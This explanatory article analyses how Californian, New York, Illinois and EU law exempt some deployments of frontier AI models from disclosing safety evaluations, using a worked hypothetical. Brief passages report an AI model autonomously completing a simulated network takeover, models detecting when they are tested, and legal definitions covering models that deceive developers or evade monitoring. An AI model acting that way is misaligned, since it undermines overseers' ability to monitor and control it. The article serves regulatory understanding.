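# Exemptions by deployment type from mandatory disclosure of frontier AI evaluations

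## What is an exemption by deployment type?

An exemption by deployment type frees the developer of an AI model from a duty to disclose its safety tests because of how the developer uses the model or gives others access to it. For example, a company may have to publish a report once it sells access to a model, but not while only its own engineers use it, even if the model and its test results are the same. The European Union and three American states have disclosure laws that work this way for the most capable models. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, New York its RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois its AI Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The EU's rules are in the AI Act of 2024 and a Code of Practice, which sets out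 how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. Many of these exemptions are contained in definitions, where newcomers can easily miss them.

### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that performs about as well as any yet built across tasks such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and operating other programs. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability alone and notes that the boundary moves. A statute needs a threshold that a company can check, so all three states use training computation of more than 10^26 operations. Mondaq puts only a handful of models above that threshold in 2026, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the testing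 organisation METR, notes that the EU's AI Office can waive the duties for a company above it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts the methods into benchmarks (standard tasks with comparable scores), red-teaming (testers play the attacker) and controlled trials (one group works with the model and another without it). It also separates tests run before the developer adds safeguards, which measure the upper limit of a dangerous ability, from tests run afterwards, which measure what the safeguards fail to stop. A reassuring score with safeguards on is little evidence that the model is safe without them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers' own staff often use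 a version without safeguards.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing body, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which illustrates what there is to disclose. The institute tested the model, made by the American developer Anthropic, on a simulated company network it had built, called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that humans would need 20 hours. The testers gave the model network access and directed it to attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

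This result shows that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network if someone directs it to the network and gives it initial access. It is still unknown whether it could do the same to a well-defended bank, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The success rate of 3 in 10 is not the maximum, because performance was still improving at the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). A month later, a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, that the earlier version had failed to complete.

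An evaluation score is nearly useless without knowing which version was tested, how much computing was used, and which safeguards and defences were in place. Even then, some doubt remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

### What counts as disclosure

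"Disclosure" can mean disclosure to the public or to government officials. Under SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These internal-use summaries go to officials with a specific need to know, and others cannot obtain them under California's public-records law.

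Regimes also differ in how much detail they require, regardless of who receives it. A summary of the test above might say that the model completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The underlying data would include the logs of all ten runs, the instructions, the tools and the computing budget. With the logs, an outsider could see whether the seven failures stopped at step 31 or at step 5. California and New York require only summaries of internal risks, and Kwon and Casper object that regulators must then take a company's description at face value. The EU's Model Report, a safety report to the AI Office under the Code of Practice, contains much more detailed results. Public access to a disclosure therefore doesn't guarantee detail, and a detailed disclosure may not be public.

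An exemption frees a developer from ever having to publish a report, whereas redaction only removes parts of a report that is published. SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keeps the full text for five years.

### Eight deployment types

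A deployment type is a way of using a model, defined by who gets access, what they get access to, and for what purpose.

| Deployment type | Who gets access | To what, and for which purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | The model, for the developer's own work |
| Access for outside testers | Government institutes, contractors, independent researchers | The model, in order to evaluate it |
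| Limited release to chosen partners | Organisations that the developer selects or vets | The model, for the partners' own work |
| Publication of outputs alone | Nobody outside the developer | Readers see texts, proofs or code from the model, never the model |
| General release | Customers or the public at large | The model on hosted servers, through a product or a programming interface |
| Release of the weights | Anyone who downloads them | The numerical parameters of the trained model, to run and alter independently |
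| Scientific research | Researchers inside or outside the developer | A model or system that serves research only |
| Military or classified use | Armed forces, intelligence agencies, their contractors | A model or system for defence or national security |

Kwon and Casper reserve the term "internal use" for a system that already performs tasks and generates value, but only inside the organisation that built it. Tinkering with a system before launch is not enough. A system in internal use may have permissions that no customer would get, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to start training runs.

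Outside testers get access to the model to find out what it does. The UK institute had early access to Mythos Preview for this purpose, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. The EU Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. Kodama and Chen add that evaluators may need the version with minimal safeguards.

Partners chosen for a limited release want to use the model for their own work. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes a release of Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Participants could use the model through Anthropic's interface and three cloud platforms, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. The company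 called this a "gated research preview", although the partners were using the model to defend real software. It also published a system card, the developer's own document on a model's tests and safeguards, so a developer can restrict access to a model and still publish information about its tests.

One model can have two deployment types at once. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted security teams and life scientists, and states that Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with safeguards, for broader release. A law that exempted limited releases would have to specify whether a report on Fable also covers Mythos, which offers some of the abilities that Fable's safeguards block.

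Publishing outputs is the oddest case, because the public learns that a powerful model exists even though no one outside the developer has used it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an internal model to which it had given about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions an earlier instance, in which tests of an unreleased model produced a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. A proof is good evidence of mathematical ability, but it can't replace a test of whether the model would help with a cyberattack.

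A developer keeps more control over a model after general release than after release of the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises earlier work by Solaiman, who arranged releases on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and by Shevlane, who described how a controlled interface lets a developer monitor use, enforce its policies and withdraw access. The developer largely loses those powers once others have a copy of the weights.

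Only purpose defines the research and military types, so they can overlap with the others. An army that rents a commercial model through the ordinary interface is a general-release customer with a military purpose. When a company's safety team trains a deliberately flawed model to study it, the work is both internal use and scientific research. A law that exempts one type and requires disclosure for the other has to specify which rule prevails.

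### The four legal forms

The least visible form of exemption is a narrow definition of the act that triggers the duty. In SB 53 that act is to "deploy", which means to make a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company's own staff are not a third party, so the definition excludes their use without mentioning it. Publishing a model's outputs also seems to fall outside the definition, since nobody receives the model. The definition also excludes access given for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", which covers testers, so this exemption depends on why the developer gives access. These exclusions remove only the duties tied to the word "deploy". A large developer that keeps its model in-house must still publish its frontier AI framework, a general account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic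 risk.

An express exclusion is easier to spot and has a broader effect. Article 2 of the AI Act, in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), exempts from the whole regulation any system or model developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. "Sole" and "exclusively" are stricter than California's "primary" purpose test, since a second, commercial purpose should rule out the exemption.

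Under a lighter duty, the law still covers the deployment but requires less of the developer. Kwon and Casper find that under the EU Code, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of safety processes for models used only internally, and that the detailed Model Report is due only when the developer places the model on the market (first makes it available in the Union). Whether the AI Act covers internal use at all is still unsettled, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

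When a developer uses a model internally, California requires a confidential report to an authority instead of a public one. The definition of "deploy" exempts the developer from the public report, while a separate clause requires the confidential one. Any description of such a model as exempt should therefore specify that it is exempt only from public reporting.

These exemptions differ from thresholds based on computing power or revenue, which exempt a model or a company regardless of how the model is used. SB 53 applies its stricter duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, a limit meant to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to its preamble. A developer with $400 million in revenue that puts a frontier model on general sale must publish a basic report, including details such as the release date and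 intended uses, but it may leave out the risk assessments however widely it sells the model. A developer with $10 billion in revenue that keeps an identical model in-house does not have to publish a transparency report for it, but must publish one with risk assessments as soon as it gives customers access.

### The reasons for exempting

Legislators and developers have six main reasons for treating some deployments differently.

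- Cost: reports take skilled staff time, and a company that adjusts its internal models every week could face a stream of them.
- Freedom to test before release: if handing a model to outside testers counted as deployment, a Californian developer would have to publish its risk assessment before the testers could contribute to it.
- Trade secrets: a detailed report can show competitors how a developer builds its models and what it plans to sell next, though redaction answers part of this worry.
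- Security: results that show where safeguards fail, or which attacks a model can carry out, may be useful to attackers.
- Scientific freedom: researchers who build a model purely to study it should be able to do so without the paperwork of a company launching a product.
- National defence: governments keep military matters out of ordinary product regulation, and the AI Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, points to public international law as the more appropriate framework.

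## Which deployments do American laws exempt?

American law on this subject is state law, and most of it derives from California's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom described the bill as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since copied much of it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, treats mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York and Illinois differ from California mainly on research, location and when the duties start.

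### What "deploy" means in California

Most of California's exemptions follow from the two-sentence definition of "deploy" in section 22757.11(e) of SB 53 (AGORA's copy). The first sentence counts giving a third party access to a model as deployment, and the second excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

The act does not define "third party". It defines an "affiliate", roughly a company under the same control as the developer, but uses the term only to add up revenue. If a developer lets a sister company that sells insurance use its model, that company is a third party in ordinary usage because it is a separate company, and the developer would have to publish a report. The developer's lawyers could reply that a group that counts as one company for revenue should also count as one for deployment, and the text does not settle the point. Contractors who work alongside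 the developer's own staff raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

The exception for testers depends on the developer's main reason for giving access. If that reason is testing, the access is not a deployment, even if the tester also gets some useful work out of the model. The recipient must also be developing or evaluating "the frontier model" itself, so giving a chemist access to the model to develop a drug is a deployment.

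The exception also applies to each grant of access separately. A developer could give its model to fifty testing organisations and would not need to produce a report until it added a paying customer.

### The public report

Section 22757.12(c) requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model as well as for a new one. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include the following:

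- the address of its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages that the model supports
- the kinds of output that it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

Only large frontier developers must also report how the model did in safety tests. They must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under their frontier AI framework. A developer can put all of this in a longer document, such as a system card.

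The summaries cover assessments the developer conducted "pursuant to" its own framework, so the framework largely determines what the public learns. A company that never promised to test for a certain ability has no result to summarise. The act limits this freedom somewhat by requiring the framework to explain which thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Because the framework is public, outsiders can see if an obvious test is missing.

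### Internal use and the word "extensively"

A large developer that keeps a frontier model in-house must give the state a confidential summary instead of publishing a report. An earlier version of the bill included internal-use assessments in its public disclosure requirements, but lawmakers removed them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Section 22757.12(d) requires a summary every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer gives in writing to the Office of Emergency Services. The act does not define "reasonable" or require the Office to approve the schedule, so it is unclear whether an annual summary would be enough.

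A developer that starts using a model the day after sending a summary may not have to mention it for three months. Models can improve a lot even in that time. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that did twice as well in the British institute's network test came only a month after the first.

The duty covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risks from internal use. Read literally, it doesn't require a developer that has made no assessment to send anything. Another provision narrows this gap by requiring the developer to describe in its framework how it assesses and manages these risks, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and to comply with that framework. But the developer writes the framework, so it decides how often and how thoroughly to assess them.

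Under SB 53, frontier developers below the revenue limit do not have to provide a framework or a summary. If such a developer trains a frontier model but never lets outsiders use it, the law imposes no regular reporting duty.

The framework must also describe how a large developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads this as requiring the company to explain its assessments and mitigations, and why it considers them adequate, before extensive in-house use. SB 53 never defines "extensively", and the obvious measures give different results. Measured by headcount, use is extensive when 5,000 employees draft emails with a model but not when three engineers let a model rewrite training code overnight without supervision, although most people who worry about internal use worry more about the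 second case.

The vagueness does limited damage because it affects only when the company must review its own safeguards, and no report is due when use becomes extensive. California could still reduce the vagueness through guidance on what a framework should contain. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices the state faces as it starts to implement the act.

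Internal use is not exempt from incident reporting. Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it, and the reporting form must cover whether the incident involved internal use. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A developer may therefore have to report a model that disables its monitoring during ordinary coding work, but not one that does so in a staged test. If the model is in-house, the state may learn of the test result only through the quarterly summary, and the public may not learn of it at all.

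The incident reports are also exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information about them.

### Risks that nobody has to assess

The required summaries all concern "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term creates further exemptions. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. And it must do so in one of three ways:

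- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53 does not require the report to include a developer's results on anything else, such as a finding that its model encourages self-harm in teenagers.

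The definition covers a model that merely helps a human with weapons, but for cyberattacks the model must act without meaningful human oversight. A test of how much the model helps a hacker who approves every step therefore seems to fall outside the definition. The British institute's test of Mythos Preview would probably fall inside it if a real attack of this kind could do enough damage, because the model worked through the steps itself after the testers had directed it to attack.

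The definition then excludes three sources of risk. The first is information publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk in this sense. Without the words "other than a foundation model", a developer could excuse its own model by pointing to a competitor's chatbot that gives the same instructions. Another is harm from a combination of the model with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

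The remaining exclusion, for "lawful activity of the federal government", is the closest thing in SB 53 to a military exemption. A developer that supplies its model to the US Air Force still owes a transparency report, because it has made the model available to a third party. The developer may leave out only the risks that arise from what the Air Force lawfully does with the model. If an ordinary customer could misuse the same ability, the risk still counts. The exclusion does not cover a state police force or a foreign army.

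### New York's exemptions for colleges and by location

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and that it closely tracks California's law in many respects. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). As in California, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report. Because the two laws are so similar, New York most likely treats internal use and outside testers as California does.

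The RAISE Act's clearest new exemption is for accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act also exempts Empire AI, a consortium and institute, by name. California's SB 53 has no such provision. New York's exemption depends on who develops the model, whereas California's definition of "deploy" depends on who receives it. A university that trains a frontier model for research would be exempt in New York, but a company that gives its own model to a university would not, because the company is still the developer. The exemption may not apply to anyone at present, since so few models exceed the computing threshold.

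New York also limits its law by location. Morrison Foerster describes it as applying only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California has no such limit, and that the limit could help New York defend the act against the constitutional objection that it regulates commerce beyond the state's borders. The limit hardly matters for a model on general sale, because some customers will be in New York, but it could matter a great deal for internal use. For example, the RAISE Act would not cover a model that a company trains in Texas and that only its staff there use.

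Summaries of New York's act differ on whether it would cover the same company if engineers in Manhattan used the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the act as covering developers who make their models available in New York, and an in-house model might not count as available. Morrison Foerster describes operating the model there as enough. Morrison Foerster's description is safer to rely on because MultiState quotes almost the same words from the act.

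Two further limits concern what counts as developing a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine says a company that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. A bank could therefore connect a frontier model to its payment systems without having to report how it tested the combined system. MultiState says the final act leaves out distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. If a developer sold a distilled model to the public and kept the larger one in-house, New York would require no transparency report for either, provided the smaller model used too little computing to count as a frontier model in its own right.

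### Illinois and research on a model

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's definition of "deploy" with one added word. The definition excludes access for the primary purpose of "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

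The added word helps academics who want to understand a model without testing it for anything in particular. If a university group gets access to study how a model represents grammar, the developer would have to argue in California that this is a form of evaluation, while in Illinois it is plainly research on the model. But the recipient must still be researching "the frontier model" itself, so the exemption does not cover research that merely uses the model, such as biologists using it to design proteins.

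Illinois has no equivalent of New York's exemption for colleges, so a private university that trained a frontier model would have the same duties as a company. The Illinois act probably does not cover public bodies such as government laboratories, because it applies to a "person" and its definition of that word ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". A state university might try to rely on that wording to claim that it is exempt.

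The list of excluded risks is the same as California's, including the exclusion for lawful federal activity. The confidential summary on internal use is nearly the same. The developer may again propose a schedule other than three months, but it must send updates "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", which gives the state's emergency management agency at least some influence. The summaries in the public report must also be machine-readable.

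Illinois's start dates create a temporary gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the framework and audit duties start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. The act gives no separate start date for the transparency report, so that duty seems to begin in 2027. But the report has to summarise assessments made under the framework, so a developer without one could argue that it has nothing to summarise in 2027. This should rarely matter in practice, because California already requires any large frontier developer to have a framework.

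Many of the differences between the states have little practical effect. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers release their models nationwide. Illinois's wider research exemption makes little difference to a developer if California still requires a public report on the same access, since anyone in Illinois can read that report online. The argument is much weaker for internal use, because a company chooses where its staff and servers are, and its summaries go to state officials who must keep them confidential.

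### The custody test in a federal bill

Congress has not passed a comparable law, though Tam, in *United States*, notes several bipartisan proposals that would require audits, incident reports or evaluations before deployment. One bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would define "deploy" as release outside the developer's custody.

This test would exempt internal use, as the state laws do. Publishing a model's outputs would also remain exempt. California's treatment of testers depends on why they get access, but under a custody test it would depend on where the model ends up. The model would leave the developer's custody if the developer sent the weights to a testing contractor, whatever the reason, but not if the contractor's staff ran their tests at the developer's offices.

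An outsider can check custody more easily than "primary purpose", because custody depends on whether somebody else's servers hold a copy of the weights rather than on the developer's state of mind. But most customers never receive a copy, and instead send requests to a model on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. A custody test therefore works for general release only if "release" includes this remote access. If the developer rents its servers, someone would also have to decide whether storing the weights there already counts as giving up custody.

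Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, could affect the state exemptions more directly. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), it would override certain state laws on AI development for three years, though the current draft would leave much of the state legislation in place.

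### One model through eight deployments and an update

Larkfield is an invented company with $2 billion in annual revenue and offices in California, New York and Illinois. In early 2028, when all three laws are fully in force, it finishes training a frontier model called L1. Over the next two years it uses L1 in each of the eight ways, one after another, then updates it. The table follows California's text and mentions New York or Illinois only where the result differs. Larkfield's own staff use L1 throughout, so the company keeps submitting confidential summaries on internal use at every step.

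| Step | What the step requires, taken alone | Where the text leaves doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Larkfield's engineers use L1 to write code | Confidential summary | Whether the use is "extensive", and whether Larkfield must send anything if it has made no assessment |
| 2. A testing institute gets L1 for a month to look for dangerous abilities | Nothing | Very little, as long as testing is the main purpose |
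| 3. Twelve banks get L1 to find flaws in their own software | Public report | Very little. Calling the release a "preview" changes nothing unless its main purpose is to test or improve L1 |
| 4. Larkfield publishes proofs that L1 wrote | Nothing for the publication | Very little, since readers receive the proofs and never the model |
| 5. Larkfield sells access to everyone | Public report | Whether L1 is still "new" after step 3 |
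| 6. Larkfield lets anyone download the weights | Public report | The same, with more at stake |
| 7. A university laboratory gets L1 | Public report if the laboratory uses L1 for its own research, nothing if it mainly evaluates L1 | Whether general study of L1 counts as evaluation. In Illinois, research on L1 is exempt |
| 8. The US Air Force gets L1 | Public report, without the risks from lawful federal activity | Whether a version retrained for the Air Force is "substantially modified" |
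| 9. Larkfield trains L1 for a few more days and updates it for all users | Nothing, unless the update is a substantial modification | What counts as substantial |

The largest doubt in the table is whether Larkfield owes a second report at step 5. It owes a report when it deploys a "new" model or a substantially modified one. It publishes that report at step 3, when twelve banks get access, before millions of people get access to the same model at step 5. The text doesn't mention a change of audience, so Larkfield could argue that L1 is no longer new and that one report is enough.

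There is a decent argument that Larkfield must publish a new version of the report once L1 is on general sale. The report must include the release date, the intended uses and the general restrictions on use, and a report written for twelve banks would then be wrong about most of these. This suggests that the legislature had a single public launch in mind and did not consider staged releases. Larkfield would be wise to publish a new version, but it is hard to point to a sentence in the law that requires it.

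Step 6 is the worst case. At step 3, Larkfield may have judged the risk acceptable because it could monitor the banks and cut off their access, but it can do neither once the weights are public. Its framework must describe how it reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model, so it probably has to look at the risks again. If the weights haven't changed, it is unclear whether Larkfield must publish what it finds.

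Step 9 depends on a rule that Larkfield writes itself. All three laws exempt small updates, assuming that New York follows California here too. In California and Illinois, the framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is "substantially modified enough" to require a report. Suppose Larkfield sets the threshold at 5% more training computation, and the update adds 1%. The update requires no report, even if L1 now completes a simulated cyberattack that it used to fail. It would require one if Larkfield had instead set the threshold at any large change in its test results. Both rules seem to satisfy the text, which also doesn't specify whether five updates of 1% each add up to a substantial modification.

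## Which deployments do the EU and Asian laws exempt?

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties on its most capable models start when it places a model on the market, though separate exclusions exempt some cases. The Act has no equivalent of California's definition of "deploy", and no article states whether "placing on the market" includes keeping a model in-house. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether a developer must evaluate a model it keeps in-house.

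The Act treats models and AI systems separately. Larkfield's L1 is a model, but it becomes part of an AI system once Larkfield connects it to a code editor and lets it change files. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them for large-scale dangers. A provider is roughly a company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. Most duties on systems concern particular uses, such as hiring or medical devices. An exclusion that covers only systems therefore does little to help a developer keep its model evaluations private.

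### Military use, work before release, and open-source models

Private contractors as well as armies can rely on Article 2(3) of the Act, which excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It covers only AI systems, whereas the Act's research exclusions cover both systems and models. If Larkfield sells L1 to the public and to the French air force, it still has to evaluate L1 like any other commercial model.

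A model that a company trains only for an army is harder to classify. The article's literal wording excludes the targeting software but not the model inside it. Still, the European Commission seems unlikely to demand a report on such a model, since the same article leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. The word "exclusively" does limit the exemption. According to the preamble, a military system comes under the Act once somebody uses it for civilian purposes or ordinary policing, even temporarily.

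Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. A testing institute can therefore examine L1 before launch without triggering any duties under the Act, unless it tests in real-world conditions. This exemption depends mainly on when the testing takes place, whereas in California the exemption depends on why Larkfield gives the institute access.

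Article 2(8) permanently exempts only a model that never leaves the laboratory. For a model that a company means to sell, it merely postpones some duties. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, treats a model's life as starting with the large training run that gives it its general abilities. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations. The provider can learn this before training ends, because companies plan their computing in advance.

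The relief for open-source models in Article 53(2) hardly matters at the frontier, because it doesn't cover systemic-risk models. Larkfield would owe the same evaluations whether it published L1's weights or sold access to the model. For other models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that uses a free and open-source licence may skip the technical documentation for authorities and the documentation for companies that build on the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model without payment, and the weights, architecture and usage information must be public. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a published summary of its training data.

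### Recital 97, sentence by sentence

EU regulations open with recitals, which are numbered paragraphs that explain the articles. Recital 97 explains when the duties on general-purpose models start, and three of its sentences are relevant to internal use.

The first of these sets the general rule that if a developer builds its own model into its own system and then offers that system or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market. So Larkfield can't avoid the duties on models by selling a chatbot built on L1 instead of L1 itself.

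The recital then exempts a model that its developer uses for "purely internal processes", if those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the use doesn't affect the rights of natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies). L1 would probably qualify if it tidied up the minutes of Larkfield's staff meetings. Screening job applicants would disqualify it, because that affects the applicants' rights even though only Larkfield's personnel department sees the output. Running the servers that deliver Larkfield's chatbot would also disqualify it, since customers would get no service without L1.

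Research on the next model is much harder to classify. Suppose L1 writes most of the training code for L2, which Larkfield plans to sell in a year. Larkfield could argue that L1 is not essential because its engineers would manage without it, only more slowly. A regulator could answer that a company whose models write most of its code can't deliver its products without them. The recital provides no test for deciding what is essential.

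The sentence straight after the exemption for internal processes matters most for frontier models. Under it, systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do. Given its position, the natural reading is that these models don't get the exemption, and L1 is far above the systemic-risk threshold. A developer's one decent reply is that the "relevant" obligations are those in the articles, which apply to providers, and a provider by definition places a model on the market. On that reading, the sentence only denies favourable treatment to systemic-risk models that are already on the market.

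*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that a recital may help a court interpret a rule but can't justify departing from what an article provides. Recital 97 has influence only because the articles are unclear. Its exemption for internal processes can't override articles that clearly cover a model, and the word "always" can't extend the law to a model that they clearly leave out.

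The Commission's guidelines have since counted internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the internal processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if they affect people's rights in the Union. This is the recital's exemption stated in reverse, and the guidelines' example does not mention systemic-risk models separately. The Commission accepts that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court can interpret the Act with authority. But it bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. A cautious developer would follow the guidelines until the Court rules otherwise.

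### Pistillo's case for covering most internal use

Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and revised his memorandum in January 2026. He argues that the Act covers most internal deployment, while accepting that the question remains open. He finds four routes into the Act, all of them in Article 2(1) and all of them concerning AI systems:

- A developer puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union", according to the Act's own definition.
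- A developer might place a system on the market by using it in its own business. The Act requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and another EU regulation defines that phrase to include use in a trader's own business.
- The Act applies to deployers in the Union, and a deployer is anyone who uses a system under its own authority. Larkfield's engineers in a Dublin office would make the company a deployer.
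- The Act applies to providers and deployers outside the Union if somebody uses the system's output inside it.

The argument based on "own use" is the strongest, because the definition comes close to describing internal deployment. The argument based on "placing on the market" is strained, and Pistillo concedes that it would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

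The Act's rule on outputs used in Europe could apply broadly. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that uses a system to do AI research abroad and sends the results to its staff in Europe. The same reasoning might apply to the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published from an unreleased model, if European mathematicians build on the proofs. Even then, the Act would cover the system that wrote the manuscripts, and that coverage alone would not lead to a report on the model's dangerous abilities.

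The most serious objection that Pistillo considers applies to all four routes. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. If the drafters had wanted to cover models in internal service, they could have mentioned putting into service for models too.

His main answer is that developers rarely use a model on its own. A model needs tools, computing power and permissions to write code or run experiments, and adding these makes it part of a system. Once the developer puts that system into service for its own staff, the model inside counts as placed on the market under Recital 97. He adds that the opposite reading would be perverse, because the Act would then cover in-house systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

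The point about perverse results is a good argument about what the law should be. As an interpretation of current law, Pistillo's argument relies heavily on a recital, since it extends "placing on the market" to a model that never reaches a market. It must also overcome the same recital's exemption for internal processes, which he quotes only in a footnote. He cites the Commission's guidelines to support the claim that internal use can count as placing on the market, but omits the condition that the use must be essential to a product or affect people's rights. The sentence on systemic-risk models would support his argument, but he doesn't rely on it.

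Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. Larkfield could argue that L1, which is used to help build L2, fits this wording exactly. The exclusion is probably better read as covering prototypes that engineers are still working on, not finished tools that do research for them. The recital supports this reading by limiting the exclusion to models whose "sole purpose" is research, development and prototyping, but the article itself does not include the word "sole".

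The Act therefore probably covers in-house systems that staff use in the Union. The Commission believes it also covers in-house models that keep a product running or affect people's rights. The case for coverage is weakest for a model that only helps with research in an office in San Francisco, although safety researchers worry most about that kind of internal use.

### How far the research exclusion reaches

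Article 2(6) contains the exclusion for scientific research, and Pistillo reads its "sole purpose" test narrowly. Science must have been the developer's only purpose both when it trained the model and when it started to use it, so L1 would not qualify merely because Larkfield assigned it to a physics project for a year. On his reading, if Larkfield built a special system for physicists around L1, the system might qualify even though the model does not.

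The Act does not define "scientific", but its preamble contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products. Pistillo separates the two by the scale and purpose of the work, criteria he draws from a similar distinction in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance per year. Research aimed at products includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant.

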